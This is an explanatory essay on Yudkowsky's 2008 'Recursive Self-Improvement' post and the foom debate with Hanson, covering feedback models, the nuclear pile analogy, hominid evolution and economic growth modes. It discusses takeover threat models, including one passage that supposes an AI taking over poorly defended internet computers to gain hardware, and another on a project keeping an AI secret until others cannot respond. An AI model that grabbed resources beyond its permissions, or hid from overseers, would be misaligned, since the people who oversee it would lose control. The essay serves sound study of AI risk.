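# Yudkowsky's "Recursive Self-Improvement" (2008): evolution, culture and economic growth as precedents for AI

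## What the post argued and the ideas it rests on

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which an AI system rewrites the algorithms it thinks with, then uses the better algorithms to find the next rewrite. The statistician I. J. Good described a version of the idea in 1965 and called it an "intelligence explosion". He argued that a machine that outdid people at every intellectual task would also outdo them at designing machines. In late 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated the idea on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky's post "Recursive Self-Improvement", published on 1 December 2008, contains the core of his case. He held that evolution, human culture and economic growth never rewrote the cognitive machinery that drove them, so their growth rates are a poor guide to how fast an AI that can rewrite its own would improve. The Machine Intelligence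 Research Institute, where Yudkowsky was a research fellow, later published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

### What the two debaters disagreed about

Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and that its impact and risk would be almost without precedent. According to Hanson's summary of 18 November, they disagreed most about how likely it was that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1 percent and took Yudkowsky to put it above 10 percent.

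The dispute over numbers rested on a dispute about method. Hanson relied on concepts that growth economists had tested over decades, and on a historical record in which growth came in a few long exponential eras. Yudkowsky trusted a trend only while its causes stayed the same. Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, depends on engineers who think at human speed. If minds a million times faster replaced them, he argued, progress should speed up, though he declined to say by how much. He called this reasoning the "weak inside view", which meant tracing causes and drawing only loose conclusions where the support falls heavily on one side.

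Yudkowsky calls the disputed event "foom", a fast and local jump in capability. "Fast" means weeks or hours rather than years or decades, and "local" means inside one AI rather than across a whole economy. The AI would end up far smarter than anything else, and it could soon produce technology that would take people decades to develop, probably including molecular nanotechnology (manufacturing at the scale of molecules). Programmers might first spend years bringing the AI to the point where it could take over its own improvement, so Yudkowsky did not expect the whole process to happen within a week.

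The time limit is looser than it looks. On 11 December Yudkowsky wrote that his argument would still hold if the foom took two years. A 2 GHz processor core performs roughly 10^15 serial steps in a week, 10^17 in two years and 10^19 in a century, and he regarded that entire range as a narrow window. Hanson answered that if the AI became visible after one year, the rest of the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought a project could keep its secret for that long. So the argument requires the AI to rise before anyone else can respond, and how fast that must be depends partly on how long the project stays secret.

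### Five levels of cause

Yudkowsky gives several reasons to expect an AI's development to go in jumps. One discovery can lead to another, in what he calls a cascade. An insight such as calculus can make many problems easy to solve. An AI might also suddenly acquire a large amount of idle computing power. Cascades and insights are common in history. Recursion is the one reason on his list that he considers new. To explain what is new about it, he sorts the causes behind any solved problem into five levels, with boundaries that he admits are semi-arbitrary.

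Designing a bridge involves five levels. Natural selection, which built the human brain, is the metacognitive level, the process that builds the thinker. The brain's neural circuitry does the thinking, at the cognitive level. People used their brains to develop methods of discovery such as science and mathematics, which are metaknowledge. With those methods they learned how gravity works, which is knowledge, and they used it to design the bridge, which is the object level.

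The post then compares two programming jobs. In the first, a human programmer writes a chess program. In the second, an AI looks for a better algorithm than the one it uses to store and retrieve its own memories.

| Level | A programmer writes a chess program | An AI improves its own memory algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognitive | Natural selection, which shaped the programmer's brain | The AI's human programmers, and now the AI as well |
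| Cognitive | The programmer's neural circuitry | The AI's algorithms, X among them |
| Metaknowledge | Ways of attacking programming problems | The AI's ways of attacking such problems |
| Knowledge | Chess and search trees | What the AI knows about memory algorithms |
| Object | The chess program | A better algorithm than X |

A sufficiently advanced AI could also write the chess program. The AI's metacognitive level would be the work of the people who wrote the AI, whereas the human programmer's was natural selection, but nothing else important would change. Writing the chess program would not change the AI itself.

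The memory job looks like any other object-level problem, and the AI tackles it with the same knowledge and algorithms. But once the AI has found the improvement, which Yudkowsky labels X+1, it can install X+1 in itself. Its answer to an object-level problem has then changed its cognitive level, and changing that level is the metacognitive level's job. Yudkowsky says the metacognitive level has "collapsed to identity" with the object level. He uses "recursion" to mean that the AI's problem is redesigning its own cognitive algorithms.

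The example assumes that the AI has some measure of "better", since an algorithm can store more but retrieve more slowly. It also assumes that the new memory helps the AI design algorithms. If the AI recalls facts faster but programs no better, the first improvement doesn't lead to another. The collapse of levels shows that a loop exists, but not how much each improvement helps the AI make the next one, and much of the dispute is about how large that effect is.

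### Why farming and science do not count

People often told Yudkowsky that humanity is already improving itself, but he refused to use the word that way. Farming fed more people and let some of them specialize as inventors, but those inventors still thought with the brains of hunter-gatherers. Science gives people instructions about how to think but leaves the brain that carries them out unchanged. Yudkowsky had already described the brain as a "protected" level in *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* (June 2008). The term comes from programming, where an interpreter runs other programs that cannot alter it. Whoever first discovered Bayes's theorem, the rule for updating a belief on new evidence, could not rewrite their own brain to reason by it. Natural selection is protected in much the same way, because genes rarely change how selection itself works.

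Yudkowsky suggests that people miss the difference because they cannot observe their own neural algorithms. They can see their knowledge and methods, so they credit their achievements to those. One has to look at a chimpanzee to see the brain design vary. He also points to early AI programs, which researchers filled with facts but which lacked the underlying algorithms, and describes each as "a tape recorder playing back human words".

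The distinction is less sharp than this suggests. In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, Yudkowsky allows that a few changes, including sex and science, did affect the meta level, and that everything went faster afterwards. On that account, the precedents contain a little of the feedback that the AI would have in full, and he calls the comparison "mere analogic reasoning". He also accepts that a difference in mechanism does not guarantee a difference in growth, and asks critics only to grant that there are two distinct mechanisms before they argue about whether the two behave alike. Hanson commented under the post that growth had opened new channels for growth before, so everything depends on how similar those occasions are to this one.

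Writers have since used the term more broadly than Yudkowsky did. Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), applies "recursive self-improvement" to any case in which AI helps to build better AI, including cases where people still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon fade. When a writer says that recursive self-improvement has begun, it helps to check which sense they mean.

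### From a bond to a feedback equation

A bond is the simplest illustration of how feedback affects growth. Suppose a $100 bond pays 10 percent a year and the owner spends the interest. The total received grows in a straight line, from $10 after one year to $20 after two and $30 after three. If the owner buys more bonds with each payment, the returns compound, and the gains are $10, $21 and $33.10. These are close to the straight line at first, but after fifty years the owner who spends the interest has received $500, while one who reinvests it has gained about $11,600.

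Yudkowsky writes the change as a step from

y = f(t)

to

dy/dt = f(y).

In the first equation, the output y depends on the elapsed time t. In the second, the rate of growth depends on the output so far, because the output has become the input. If f multiplies its input by a constant m, the first equation gives y = m·t, the spender's straight line. The second gives dy/dt = m·y, and if y starts at 1, the solution is the exponential y = e^(m·t).

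The same step produces faster growth if f is an exponential, which is roughly how technology has grown with human brains working on it. The equation then becomes dy/dt = e^y, whose solution reaches infinity at a finite date. Yudkowsky mentioned this equation in his follow-up post, "Hard Takeoff", but rejected it as a literal forecast. He did not think that anyone could solve such equations and get a description of a real self-improving AI, which would meet bottlenecks, windfalls and sudden insights, all magnified by the feedback. He took one qualitative point from the mathematics: "The future contains a feedback loop that the past does not."

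That sentence needs a careful reading, because reinvestment was already common before AI. Bonds compound, farm surpluses pay for more farms, and Yudkowsky himself says that knowledge feeds on knowledge. The bond example therefore illustrates feedback in general and doesn't distinguish AI from an ordinary economy. The sentence is true only if the missing loop is the one that runs through the cognitive level, and the argument about levels has to show why closing that loop matters more than closing the others.

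Economists and AI researchers have since worked with a more flexible version of the equation, dA/dt = kA^r, where A is the AI's ability, k is a rate constant, and the returns exponent r measures how strongly present ability speeds further improvement. If r is below 1, growth is slower than exponential. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential, as with the bond. If r is above 1, the curve reaches infinity at a finite date, though Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. He also corrects the equation to reflect that real improvement comes in steps, because an AI must finish building its successor before the successor can help. He calls the length of a step the generation time. However much each step adds, ability can reach infinity at a finite date only if the generation time shrinks toward zero quickly enough. With steps of fixed length, even r = 2 yields a double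 exponential, which is enormous but always finite.

Ord also raises the difficulty that intelligence, unlike the money in the bond example, has no generally accepted unit. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo rating scale. But Elo is logarithmic, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Any claim that brains improved linearly, or that knowledge grew exponentially, therefore depends on the choice of scale.

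### The nuclear pile

Compounding explains why growth might speed up. Yudkowsky used an analogy from nuclear physics to explain why a self-improving AI might do almost nothing and then a great deal. A week earlier, in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, he had described the pile of graphite and uranium that Enrico Fermi's team built in a squash court at the University of Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons from one fission that go on to cause another. (This k is unrelated to the rate constant in Ord's equation.) The chain reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if it is above 1.

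Fermi calculated that k would pass 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. On 2 December, with 57 layers in place, the team drew out the last control rod in stages. The radiation rose and leveled off after each pull, until they drew the rod out another twelve inches and it kept climbing. With k at 1.0006, the radiation doubled every two minutes for the 28 minutes that Fermi let the pile run.

In "Recursive Self-Improvement" Yudkowsky sets that figure beside 0.9994. The two differ by about a tenth of a percent. Start each chain with one unit and let it run for 10,000 generations:

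- 0.9994^10,000 ≈ 0.0025
- 1.0006^10,000 ≈ 400

At the pace of Fermi's pile, those 10,000 generations would take about 17 minutes. The small difference becomes large through repetition, without any jump in the underlying physics.

"Hard Takeoff" also uses the pile to explain what more hardware could do for an AI. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that improves itself so slowly that the changes it has already planned would take fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers on the internet, or rents a bigger cloud. He compares this to adding uranium to the pile. Each neutron follows the same rule as before, but it has more uranium to travel through and a better chance of hitting something, so the pile can go from subcritical to supercritical. He limits the point to an AI that is already improving itself, and says more hardware would not rescue a stupid one.

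Yudkowsky's analogy concerns only the moment when a single nuclear pile goes critical. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, separates that event from the historical leap in explosive power, which people tend to confuse with it. In 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT, and by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as potent. Grace attributes that leap mainly to the move from chemical to nuclear reactions, two natural sources of energy with nothing in between, and sees no obvious counterpart in AI. Older explosives also used chain reactions, so the chain reaction cannot explain the leap.

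Yudkowsky himself noted another limit of the fission analogy. Every fission is much like the last, but the same software improvement can't be applied twice to the same line of code, so each improvement has to be a new invention. He therefore didn't expect an AI's progress to follow a smooth exponential that could be calculated, and proposed only a rough estimate of its average multiplication factor. Such an estimate is probably too imprecise when a difference of a tenth of a percent can decide the outcome. Fermi could calculate this factor, k, in advance, but researchers have only rough and noisy measures of AI ability. Ord warns that close to such a threshold, they would find it extremely hard to tell which side they were on.

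The deepest mismatch lies in the number of variables. A pile has two, the fuel and the neutrons. The fuel and its arrangement set k, and the neutrons then multiply or die away:

dN/dt = ((k − 1)/T)·N

Here N is the number of neutrons and T is the generation time. Firing extra neutrons into a subcritical pile gives a brighter flash but doesn't change k. The simplest model of self-improvement, dy/dt = m·y, has a single variable, intelligence, which drives its own growth. It has no threshold, since any positive starting value grows forever. The equation that Yudkowsky uses to introduce recursion therefore cannot produce the stall that the pile illustrates.

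The threshold returns if the gain depends on intelligence itself, so that a weak designer finds no worthwhile improvements and a strong one finds many. Fire is then the closer comparison, because a fire's own heat determines whether it keeps burning. Alternatively, one can keep two variables, treating new improvements as the neutrons and the AI's overall ability as the fuel. The improvements then add to the fuel, which neutrons never do, and this raises k. They also use up the easy discoveries, which lowers it. Nuclear physics doesn't help judge which effect is larger, so Yudkowsky turns to history.

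### The argument in premises

Set out in steps, with some help from "Hard Takeoff", the argument runs as follows.

1. Natural selection built brains while its own workings stayed roughly constant. Human brains then built science, technology and economies while their own design stayed roughly constant.
2. Under those conditions brains improved at a steady or slightly rising rate, and technology grew exponentially or somewhat faster. Returns did not fall off steeply on the way to human intelligence.
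3. An AI that becomes good enough at AI research can rewrite its own cognitive algorithms, and some of the rewrites will make it better at finding more.
4. This closes a feedback loop through the cognitive level that none of the precedents had, so extending their growth curves will not predict the AI's.
5. Such a loop magnifies small differences in returns. Self-improvement either dies out or runs away, and only a narrow range of diminishing returns would give a pace that people could follow.
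6. The physical limits on intelligence lie far above the human level, so a runaway process has a long way to go before it stops.
7. The runaway happens inside one AI, because human brains are not open to the same kind of rewriting. Yudkowsky barely touches on this premise in the post, and it is the one that Hanson most disputed.

If all seven hold, an AI will make little progress on its own while it is weak, then "foom" (rapidly improve itself) once its programmers push it past the threshold.

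## Natural selection and the evolution of brains

Natural selection produced the cognitive algorithms that people think with, so in "Recursive Self-Improvement" Yudkowsky treats its record as his first data point on how hard such algorithms are to improve. He models selection as a search whose resources and efficiency stayed roughly constant for hundreds of millions of years. It searches without insight, trying only small variations on existing genomes, whereas an engineer who understands a problem can skip most of the bad solutions.

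One adaptation can still make others more likely. A genome with more brain genes has more places where a useful mutation can occur, and with better error correction, fewer mutations are fatal. Yudkowsky acknowledged disagreement about whether brain evolution had sped up over time, but if it had, he would credit mainly these effects. He described the pace as "linear or mildly accelerating".

### What the record implies about returns

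If better brains had become much harder for evolution to find, the later stages of human evolution should have taken far longer than the earlier ones. Yudkowsky points out that the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. Nor did evolution produce *Australopithecus*, an earlier hominid with a smaller brain, a few million years after the first neurons and then take another 800 million years to produce humans.

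The fossil dates support Yudkowsky, but less strongly than he implies. *Homo habilis* appears about 2.4 million years ago, *Homo erectus* about 1.9 million and *Homo sapiens* about 0.3 million, so the second step took roughly three times as long as the first. In 2013 he compared the time from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* with the time from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*, and in that comparison the later step is shorter. Testing for a tenfold increase in time can only rule out a very steep slowdown. There is also no way to check whether any two of these steps improved thinking by the same amount.

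As evidence of what human intelligence required, Yudkowsky also notes that the human brain is about three times the size expected for a primate of human build, and the prefrontal cortex about six times. People can make things far beyond any chimpanzee's abilities, but their brains don't need a hundred times a chimpanzee's computing power or a thousand times as many genes.

A simple equation shows what Yudkowsky infers from this. Let q be the quality of brain design, P the strength of selection for better brains, and R(q) the improvement that a unit of selection buys at that quality:

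dq/dt = P·R(q)

If P was constant and q rose steadily, then R(q) did not fall. In Yudkowsky's terms, the search for better brains did not have diminishing returns, at least up to the human level.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, describes the opposite possibility, an "intelligence fizzle". Suppose an AI that spends w units of thought on improving itself gains only log(w). Reinvesting the gain gives log(w + log(w)), which is barely larger. If w is a million, the first gain is about 13.8, and reinvestment adds roughly 0.00001. Yudkowsky cites the hominid record as evidence against this possibility, because evolution did not need exponentially more time for each further gain.

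For an AI that designs minds, P is no longer constant, since a better designer searches better. Suppose its design effort grows in proportion to q, while returns fall as q^(−b). The equation becomes

dq/dt = c·q^(1−b)

This is the growth equation from the previous section with r = 1 − b, and growth is exponential when returns are constant (b = 0). So if Yudkowsky reads the record correctly, a mind designer should grow at least exponentially. But the constant c, which determines whether the doubling time is a week or a decade, can't be determined from the record.

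### Whether selection stayed constant

The inference fails if P, the strength of selection for intelligence, changed. If P tripled while brains improved at a steady rate, each unit of selection produced only a third as much improvement as before.

Tim Tyler, a commenter under the post, argued that the feedback loop Yudkowsky called new was ancient, because brains had been influencing their own evolution through mate choice for millions of years. An animal choosing a partner uses prediction, analogy and its other mental abilities, and the choice affects the next generation's genes. A demanding female can also make a suitor reveal how healthy he is, which informs her choice.

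Yudkowsky replied by imagining a cavewoman who falls in love with a caveman because of a slight mutation in his visual cortex. The mutation is useless in itself, but she foresees that it will open the way to further useful mutations. Nobody chooses a mate for that reason, and sexual selection increases the pressure on certain traits without foresight, often favoring traits that don't help survival at all. Tyler then made a similar distinction himself, writing that intelligent selection was old and that the future would add intelligent design.

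The reply defends the claim that evolution lacked foresight much better than the claim that its search had constant strength. Yudkowsky himself suggests in his post that selection on brains may have intensified over the last few million years, and names sexual selection as a likely reason. He later noted in "Hard Takeoff" that this intensification had a limit, because the more one trait determines who breeds, the less any other trait can affect breeding success.

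By 2013 Yudkowsky accepted that selection pressure had probably been increasing over hominid history. He calls his comparison of the hominid intervals "incredibly oversimplified" in a footnote, but adds that a fuller analysis leads to roughly the same conclusion. Rising pressure need not weaken his argument. Selection favors better brains only while they lead to more surviving offspring, so growing pressure suggests that the reproductive benefit of intelligence grew as intelligence increased.

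The return that matters for AI depends on how hard it is to find the next improvement in brain design, not on how many more children a cleverer hominid raises. Growing selection pressure is evidence that this reproductive advantage rose. But improvements could have become harder to find at the same time, with stronger selection making up the difference, and the fossils would look the same.

### Bigger brains or better software

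In *New report*, the post that announced the 2013 paper, Yudkowsky writes that he thinks most of the difference between *Australopithecus* and *Homo sapiens* was probably improved software, and that brain size grew in response. He rejects reading the size figures as a scaling law in which tripling brain size produces the gap between an ape and a person.

The reasoning comes from economics. Brain tissue is expensive to run, so evolution should enlarge a brain until the benefit of a little more tissue just equals its cost. With s for brain size, B for the benefit and c now standing for the cost of each extra unit of tissue, the brain stops growing where

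∂B/∂s = c

If hominid brains kept growing, then extra brain tissue had become either more useful or easier to sustain. Yudkowsky assumes it had become more useful and credits better wiring. He had already sketched this idea in 2008, describing modern brain size as a new equilibrium that followed from better software. However, a richer diet would also have enlarged the brain by making tissue easier to sustain, with no change in the brain's algorithms. Tyler mentioned a theory of this kind in the comments.

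Comparative neuroscience gives some support to the rival view that the human brain is an ordinary primate brain made larger. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel found that it has about 86 billion neurons, roughly the number expected for a primate brain of its size. Neuroanatomists also disagree about whether the human prefrontal cortex is larger than scaling alone would predict, which makes Yudkowsky's sixfold figure less secure. A neuron count can't show whether the wiring changed. Still, if evolution mostly added more of the same tissue, the hominid record contains little evidence about redesigning algorithms, which is what Yudkowsky's argument concerns.

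Biological brains give mixed evidence about the returns to adding hardware. According to Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, larger brains gain some economies of scale. Signals can take more paths, so each one carries more information and neurons can fire less often. But the physicist Vijay Balasubramanian thinks it "very likely" that adding brain cells eventually brings diminishing returns, and a larger brain also uses more energy. A computer has a different energy budget, so the energy limit doesn't transfer directly to AI. Yudkowsky writes that hominid brains took about five million years to grow fivefold, while a successful AI might spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

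### A lineage that succeeded

Phil Goetz, another commenter, objected that the rapid evolution from chimpanzee to human proves little unless evolution reliably produces ever more intelligent creatures. Conditions may have favored intelligence for a while by luck. Only creatures whose ancestors had such luck can study their own history, so they will find rapid gains in intelligence there even if such gains are rare.

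Michael Vassar, later the president of Yudkowsky's institute, replied that such luck should be spread evenly over the whole history leading to humans, rather than concentrated in the last stretch. A standard model of improbable evolutionary steps, due to the physicist Brandon Carter, shows how far this reply holds. A step that would usually need much longer than the four billion years or so that life has had is about equally likely to happen in any given year. On the few planets where it happens in time, it is therefore equally likely to fall anywhere in the period, so its date does not indicate how hard it was.

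That supports Goetz's general worry, since a fast step in a successful lineage might still have been a very hard one. It also supports Vassar, because an improbable step had about a one in 800 chance of falling in the final five million years, so a series of them there would be a remarkable coincidence. The exception is the last such step, because observers appear soon after it. The timing of human evolution could therefore be consistent with one extremely improbable recent step, but probably not with several.

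Yudkowsky's 2013 paper has a section on correcting for this bias. The correction matters most when inferring from human evolution that intelligence is easy to produce, and less for the claim that many successive improvements came at a steady pace. Goetz's suggestion about favorable conditions is harder to dismiss, because a temporary boost to selection can also raise P.

### Beyond the human level

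Even a perfect record of hominid evolution would stop at humans, and it would describe a blind search. To apply it to AI, Yudkowsky has to extrapolate beyond human intelligence and from blind search to a designer that understands what it is doing. He acknowledged that design with insight might meet diminishing returns where evolution had not, but he thought this unlikely. He asked why anyone who believed that designers quickly use up the easy improvements should expect them to run out at the human level rather than far above it.

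Hanson (2010), in *Is the City-ularity Near?*, gave a reason to doubt that insight helps so much. Nobody expects a brilliant theory of cities to yield a design so good that its owners take over the world. Cities work well because people got many details right, and the details depend on one another. Hanson thought minds were similar, too intricate for anyone to know enough to redesign them on a vast scale. If so, a designer might have to proceed by small trials, much as evolution did, but could run them far faster.

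Hanson and Yudkowsky had already argued in December 2008 about whether the argument from brain evolution extends above human intelligence. Hanson wrote that he had "yet to comprehend" how the sizes of chimpanzee and human brains showed that mind design avoids diminishing returns. Yudkowsky answered that he expected diminishing returns eventually, but not by the human level, and he thought they would not set in for some time after that. One reason was that humans are probably close to the minimum intelligence that can build a technological civilization, because if a smaller change to a chimpanzee had been enough, the resulting creatures would have built one first. He saw no obvious reason for the ceiling on intelligence to be just above that minimum.

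The second is that human thinking has visible flaws. Scientists spend most of their time on false leads, favorite theories and ordinary life, and Yudkowsky estimated that removing this waste would speed up the cognitive part of research at least a thousandfold. Hanson disagreed, saying he could tell that a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car. Hanson seems right here. Although the flaws are good evidence that better minds are possible, they are weak evidence that the improvements are easy to find.

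*Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) describes a related argument that many people find intuitive. The gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee is immense compared with the gap between an average person and Einstein, whether measured by evolutionary effort, number of neurons or brain structure. An AI that took ten years to get from mouse to chimpanzee might therefore get from average person to Einstein in a day. This assumes that the relative difficulty of these steps is the same for an AI as it was for evolution, but Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that the difficulty curves for evolution, human engineers and AI engineers "are almost certainly different".

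### What evolution was selecting for

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano based his objection on that difference. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* presents him as Hanson's successor in the debate, and credits his 2018 post "Takeoff Speeds" with reviving some of Hanson's arguments and adding new ones. Christiano expects AI to transform the world gradually, with somewhat weaker systems having large effects before the strongest arrive. Chimpanzees look like a counterexample, because they are close relatives of humans and have similar brains, yet have almost no technology.

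Christiano answers that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not for the ability to produce technology. Chimpanzees are poor at engineering partly because their ancestors were not selected for it. When a brain capable of engineering happened to evolve, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. AI companies, by contrast, invest in useful abilities at every stage, so they should find the intermediate versions that evolution did not favor.

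Yudkowsky discussed the post with Christiano in September 2021 and granted part of this. He said generality should follow a somewhat different curve in AI, because people train AI systems to be general and evolution did not select for generality. His examples were GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, and MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which he said covered a wide range of tasks while being shallower than a chimpanzee.

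But Yudkowsky thought Christiano was explaining away the best available data point and then going back to assuming smooth progress without separate evidence for it. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the human brain's "tech" but less than 10 percent of its impact. Selection works by adding genes, and it didn't have time to add very many. Yet brains that evolved for chipping flint and outwitting rivals could also build nuclear plants. So there is a small design change that produces a huge range of abilities at once, whatever evolution was selecting for.

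He also asked which earlier company had 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value. That comparison is weaker because markets can reward a small lead disproportionately, so a company's impact can jump without a similar jump in ability.

Christiano's objection is compatible with the claim that a small change in design can have enormous effects. It weakens the use of that claim to forecast AI progress, since developers may reach the same ability through many intermediate systems that are each useful. Yudkowsky had been more cautious in 2008, when he wrote in "Hard Takeoff" that the gap between chimpanzees and humans was only a light suggestion of a threshold in general intelligence, because the two lineages had been apart long enough for many separate adaptations to accumulate.

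Yudkowsky also considered what the decisive change in human brain evolution might have been. The brain may have gained an ability to model or control itself, in which case an AI might make a similar leap on acquiring that ability. Or a change in motivation, such as greater curiosity, may have put existing abilities to new uses. In that case he would expect no such leap in AI, only systems that were more capable at early stages than the history of evolution would suggest. His 2013 paper also considers the possibility that much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees was a one-time gain from being able to accumulate knowledge. If so, a single human brain may be less superior to a chimpanzee's than human achievements suggest.

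## Human knowledge, economic growth and Hanson's replies

Yudkowsky's second and third precedents, human culture and the economy, cover roughly the last ten thousand years. In that time human brains hardly changed, while knowledge and wealth grew enormously. He mentions the economic historian Gregory Clark's proposal that some populations evolved to be more patient and industrious between 1200 and 1800. Yudkowsky argues that even if Clark is right, evolution only adjusted a few existing traits and did not build new mental machinery.

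Knowledge helps people produce more knowledge, with a multiplication factor above 1 in the nuclear pile analogy. Science and professional specialization sped this up further. Goods also lead to more goods, because farm surpluses support more people and investors put their returns into more production. Yudkowsky concludes that human brains produced exponential or slightly faster progress even though the brains themselves stayed the same.

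Yudkowsky qualified the argument in a postscript written just after the post, saying he had called the growth of knowledge exponential out of habit. He still thought that goods clearly grow exponentially, because people reinvest them, and that productivity per worker probably does too. But he wasn't sure that humanity had learned as much since 1938 as in all earlier history, even if it had produced more goods. This weakens the precedent where it matters most for AI, because a program that improves its own algorithms is accumulating knowledge, while the growth he still confidently calls exponential is partly growth in farms and factories.

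### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson divides the same history into a few long eras of steady exponential growth, separated by abrupt jumps. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) fits this pattern to 54 estimates of world output covering two million years. Most of the early figures are population estimates, converted to output by assuming that people lived near subsistence. In the May 2000 revision, Hanson's preferred model has three economic modes, and he adds the growth of animal brains as a possible earlier one.

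| Mode | Doubling time | Speedup over previous mode | Doublings during the mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | unknown | about 16 |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 150 times | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 145 times | more than 9.2 |

If the next jump is as large as one of these three, the economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In his abstract for the final version, Hanson wrote of "days, not years". In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, June 2008), he used rounder doubling times of 250,000, 900 and 15 years, and forecast a new one of a week to a month.

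The forecast depends heavily on how the eras are joined. Hanson's preferred model combines an old mode x and a new mode y as

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

where a high value of a gives a sharp switch and a value near zero a very gradual one. He estimates a at 2.4 for farming and 0.094 for industry. On this model the industrial transition is still under way, which is how industry can have a doubling time of 6.3 years when nobody has observed one in world output. A simpler model that just adds four exponentials fits almost as well, and it puts the next doubling time anywhere from about two and a half weeks to four years.

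World output has since grown more slowly than the 6.3-year figure implies. Hanson's model places the midpoint of the transition in 2020, when growth should be the average of the old and new rates and output should double in about 12.5 years. According to the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, world output in 2019 was twice that of 2000, a doubling time of 19 years. Starting from the 15 years in the Spectrum article, a 60- to 250-fold jump in the growth rate gives a new doubling time of three weeks to three months, longer than the article's range. That would still be an astonishing change, but the estimate rests on two or three past jumps.

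In the Spectrum article, Hanson expects such a jump to come from machines that can do most human mental work, probably computer emulations of scanned human brains. His explanation does not require an AI that rewrites itself. Factories could produce these machine workers far faster than parents can raise children, and their cost would fall with the cost of computing. Hanson and Yudkowsky both expect growth to speed up dramatically, but they disagree about the cause and about whether one AI could get far ahead of everyone else.

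### Testing the levels against history

Hanson first objected before Yudkowsky published "Recursive Self-Improvement", in *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism* (23 June 2008), a reply to "Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion". He took Yudkowsky to be saying that deeper innovations cause larger speedups. New optimizers, such as natural selection or human culture, would cause the largest, followed by changes to how an existing optimizer works, such as sex or science, and then ordinary inventions.

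Hanson thought history didn't fit Yudkowsky's account. The main events in the fossil record are the first cells, filamentous bacteria, complex cells, sexual reproduction and animals, and perhaps two of these five changed how evolution worked. He argued that human culture barely shows up in that record by comparison, though a commenter pointed out that large North American mammals vanished at about the time humans arrived. He also argued that the jumps in growth that came with humans, farming and industry were similar in size, whereas on Yudkowsky's account the first should have been by far the largest. This last argument is weaker than it looks, because measuring the jump to humans means comparing the growth of animal brains with the growth of an economy, and Hanson concedes in his own paper that the two are not directly comparable.

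Hanson's arguments about farming and industry were stronger. Writing can't have caused farming, since few people could write and what they wrote didn't help farmers. Scientific thinking appeared in many times and places without starting an industrial revolution, and he guessed that networks of specialists mattered more. He also doubted that being able to change one's own design brings the wisdom to do it well.

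Yudkowsky replied that Hanson was over-interpreting him and that he had not been thinking of farming. He would count it as important because it supported specialists and a hundred times as many brains. In two posts on 21 November he added that growth is a poor measure of how well a process searches for improvements. For example, if a new kind of wolf uses 10 percent more energy to hunt 20 percent better and prey is limited, the new wolves replace the old ones and the wolf population falls. He also denied that only deep changes matter, since an ordinary innovation can have a huge effect by making others possible.

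Hanson answered that if Yudkowsky could not connect his concepts to the historical record, he had better have other data for them. Yudkowsky said he needed much less precision than someone forecasting a doubling time, because he was only asking whether progress would fall within the narrow range that allows a smooth takeoff. The wolf example is a good defense, but it weakens the argument Yudkowsky made ten days later, that the historical record made a smooth takeoff even less likely. If output is such an indirect sign of how well people search for improvements, it can't support that conclusion very strongly either.

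### Which abstractions to trust

By then Hanson and Yudkowsky were arguing about how to reason about an unprecedented event. Hanson held that every comparison keeps some details and drops others, and he trusted growth economists to know which ones matter. Yudkowsky distinguished two ways to predict that Socrates will die if he drinks hemlock. The first relies on the fact that other people who drank it died, and the second on knowing what the poison does to nerves and muscles. He argued that only the second method works for something that has never happened before, and only if its parts are familiar.

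When Hanson returned to this point in his comment under "Recursive Self-Improvement", Yudkowsky compared extending the old trends to predicting how a bird will fly outside the atmosphere. He wrote that an abstraction too coarse to represent the new feedback loop can't show that the loop makes no difference.

Two days later, in "Test Near, Apply Far", Hanson argued that people should test new theories where evidence is plentiful. Companies often asked him whether prediction markets could forecast the distant future. He said they could, but that anyone who doubted such markets should test them on questions that would soon be settled. Yudkowsky asked how this rule would have worked before humans existed, and which concepts, tested only on earlier life, would have predicted what human intelligence would do. Hanson accepted that some observers in that position might not have had enough evidence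 to predict this well.

On 4 December Yudkowsky argued that a model can fit the past without the past supporting all of it. Some growth economists describe new ideas as combinations of old ones. If people combine N ideas three at a time, there are

N! / (3!(N − 3)!)

possibilities, which is already 161,700 for a hundred ideas. The models then use only the conclusion that there are more ideas than people to explore them. Any other theory with that conclusion fits the data equally well, so the fit is no evidence about where ideas come from.

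Yudkowsky also applied this standard to Hanson's paper about growth with machine workers, which did not account for minds that think faster than people. Hanson explained that economists start with a single quantity of labor, which combines the number of workers with their hours, speed and training. Yudkowsky answered that nine women can't have a baby in one month. He argued that someone with computers a hundred times faster could run the same researchers at a hundred times the speed, or run more researchers, and would choose whichever worked best. The gain must therefore be at least as large as that from giving the original researchers a hundred times as long. Hanson agreed that a model could reasonably treat speed separately in research.

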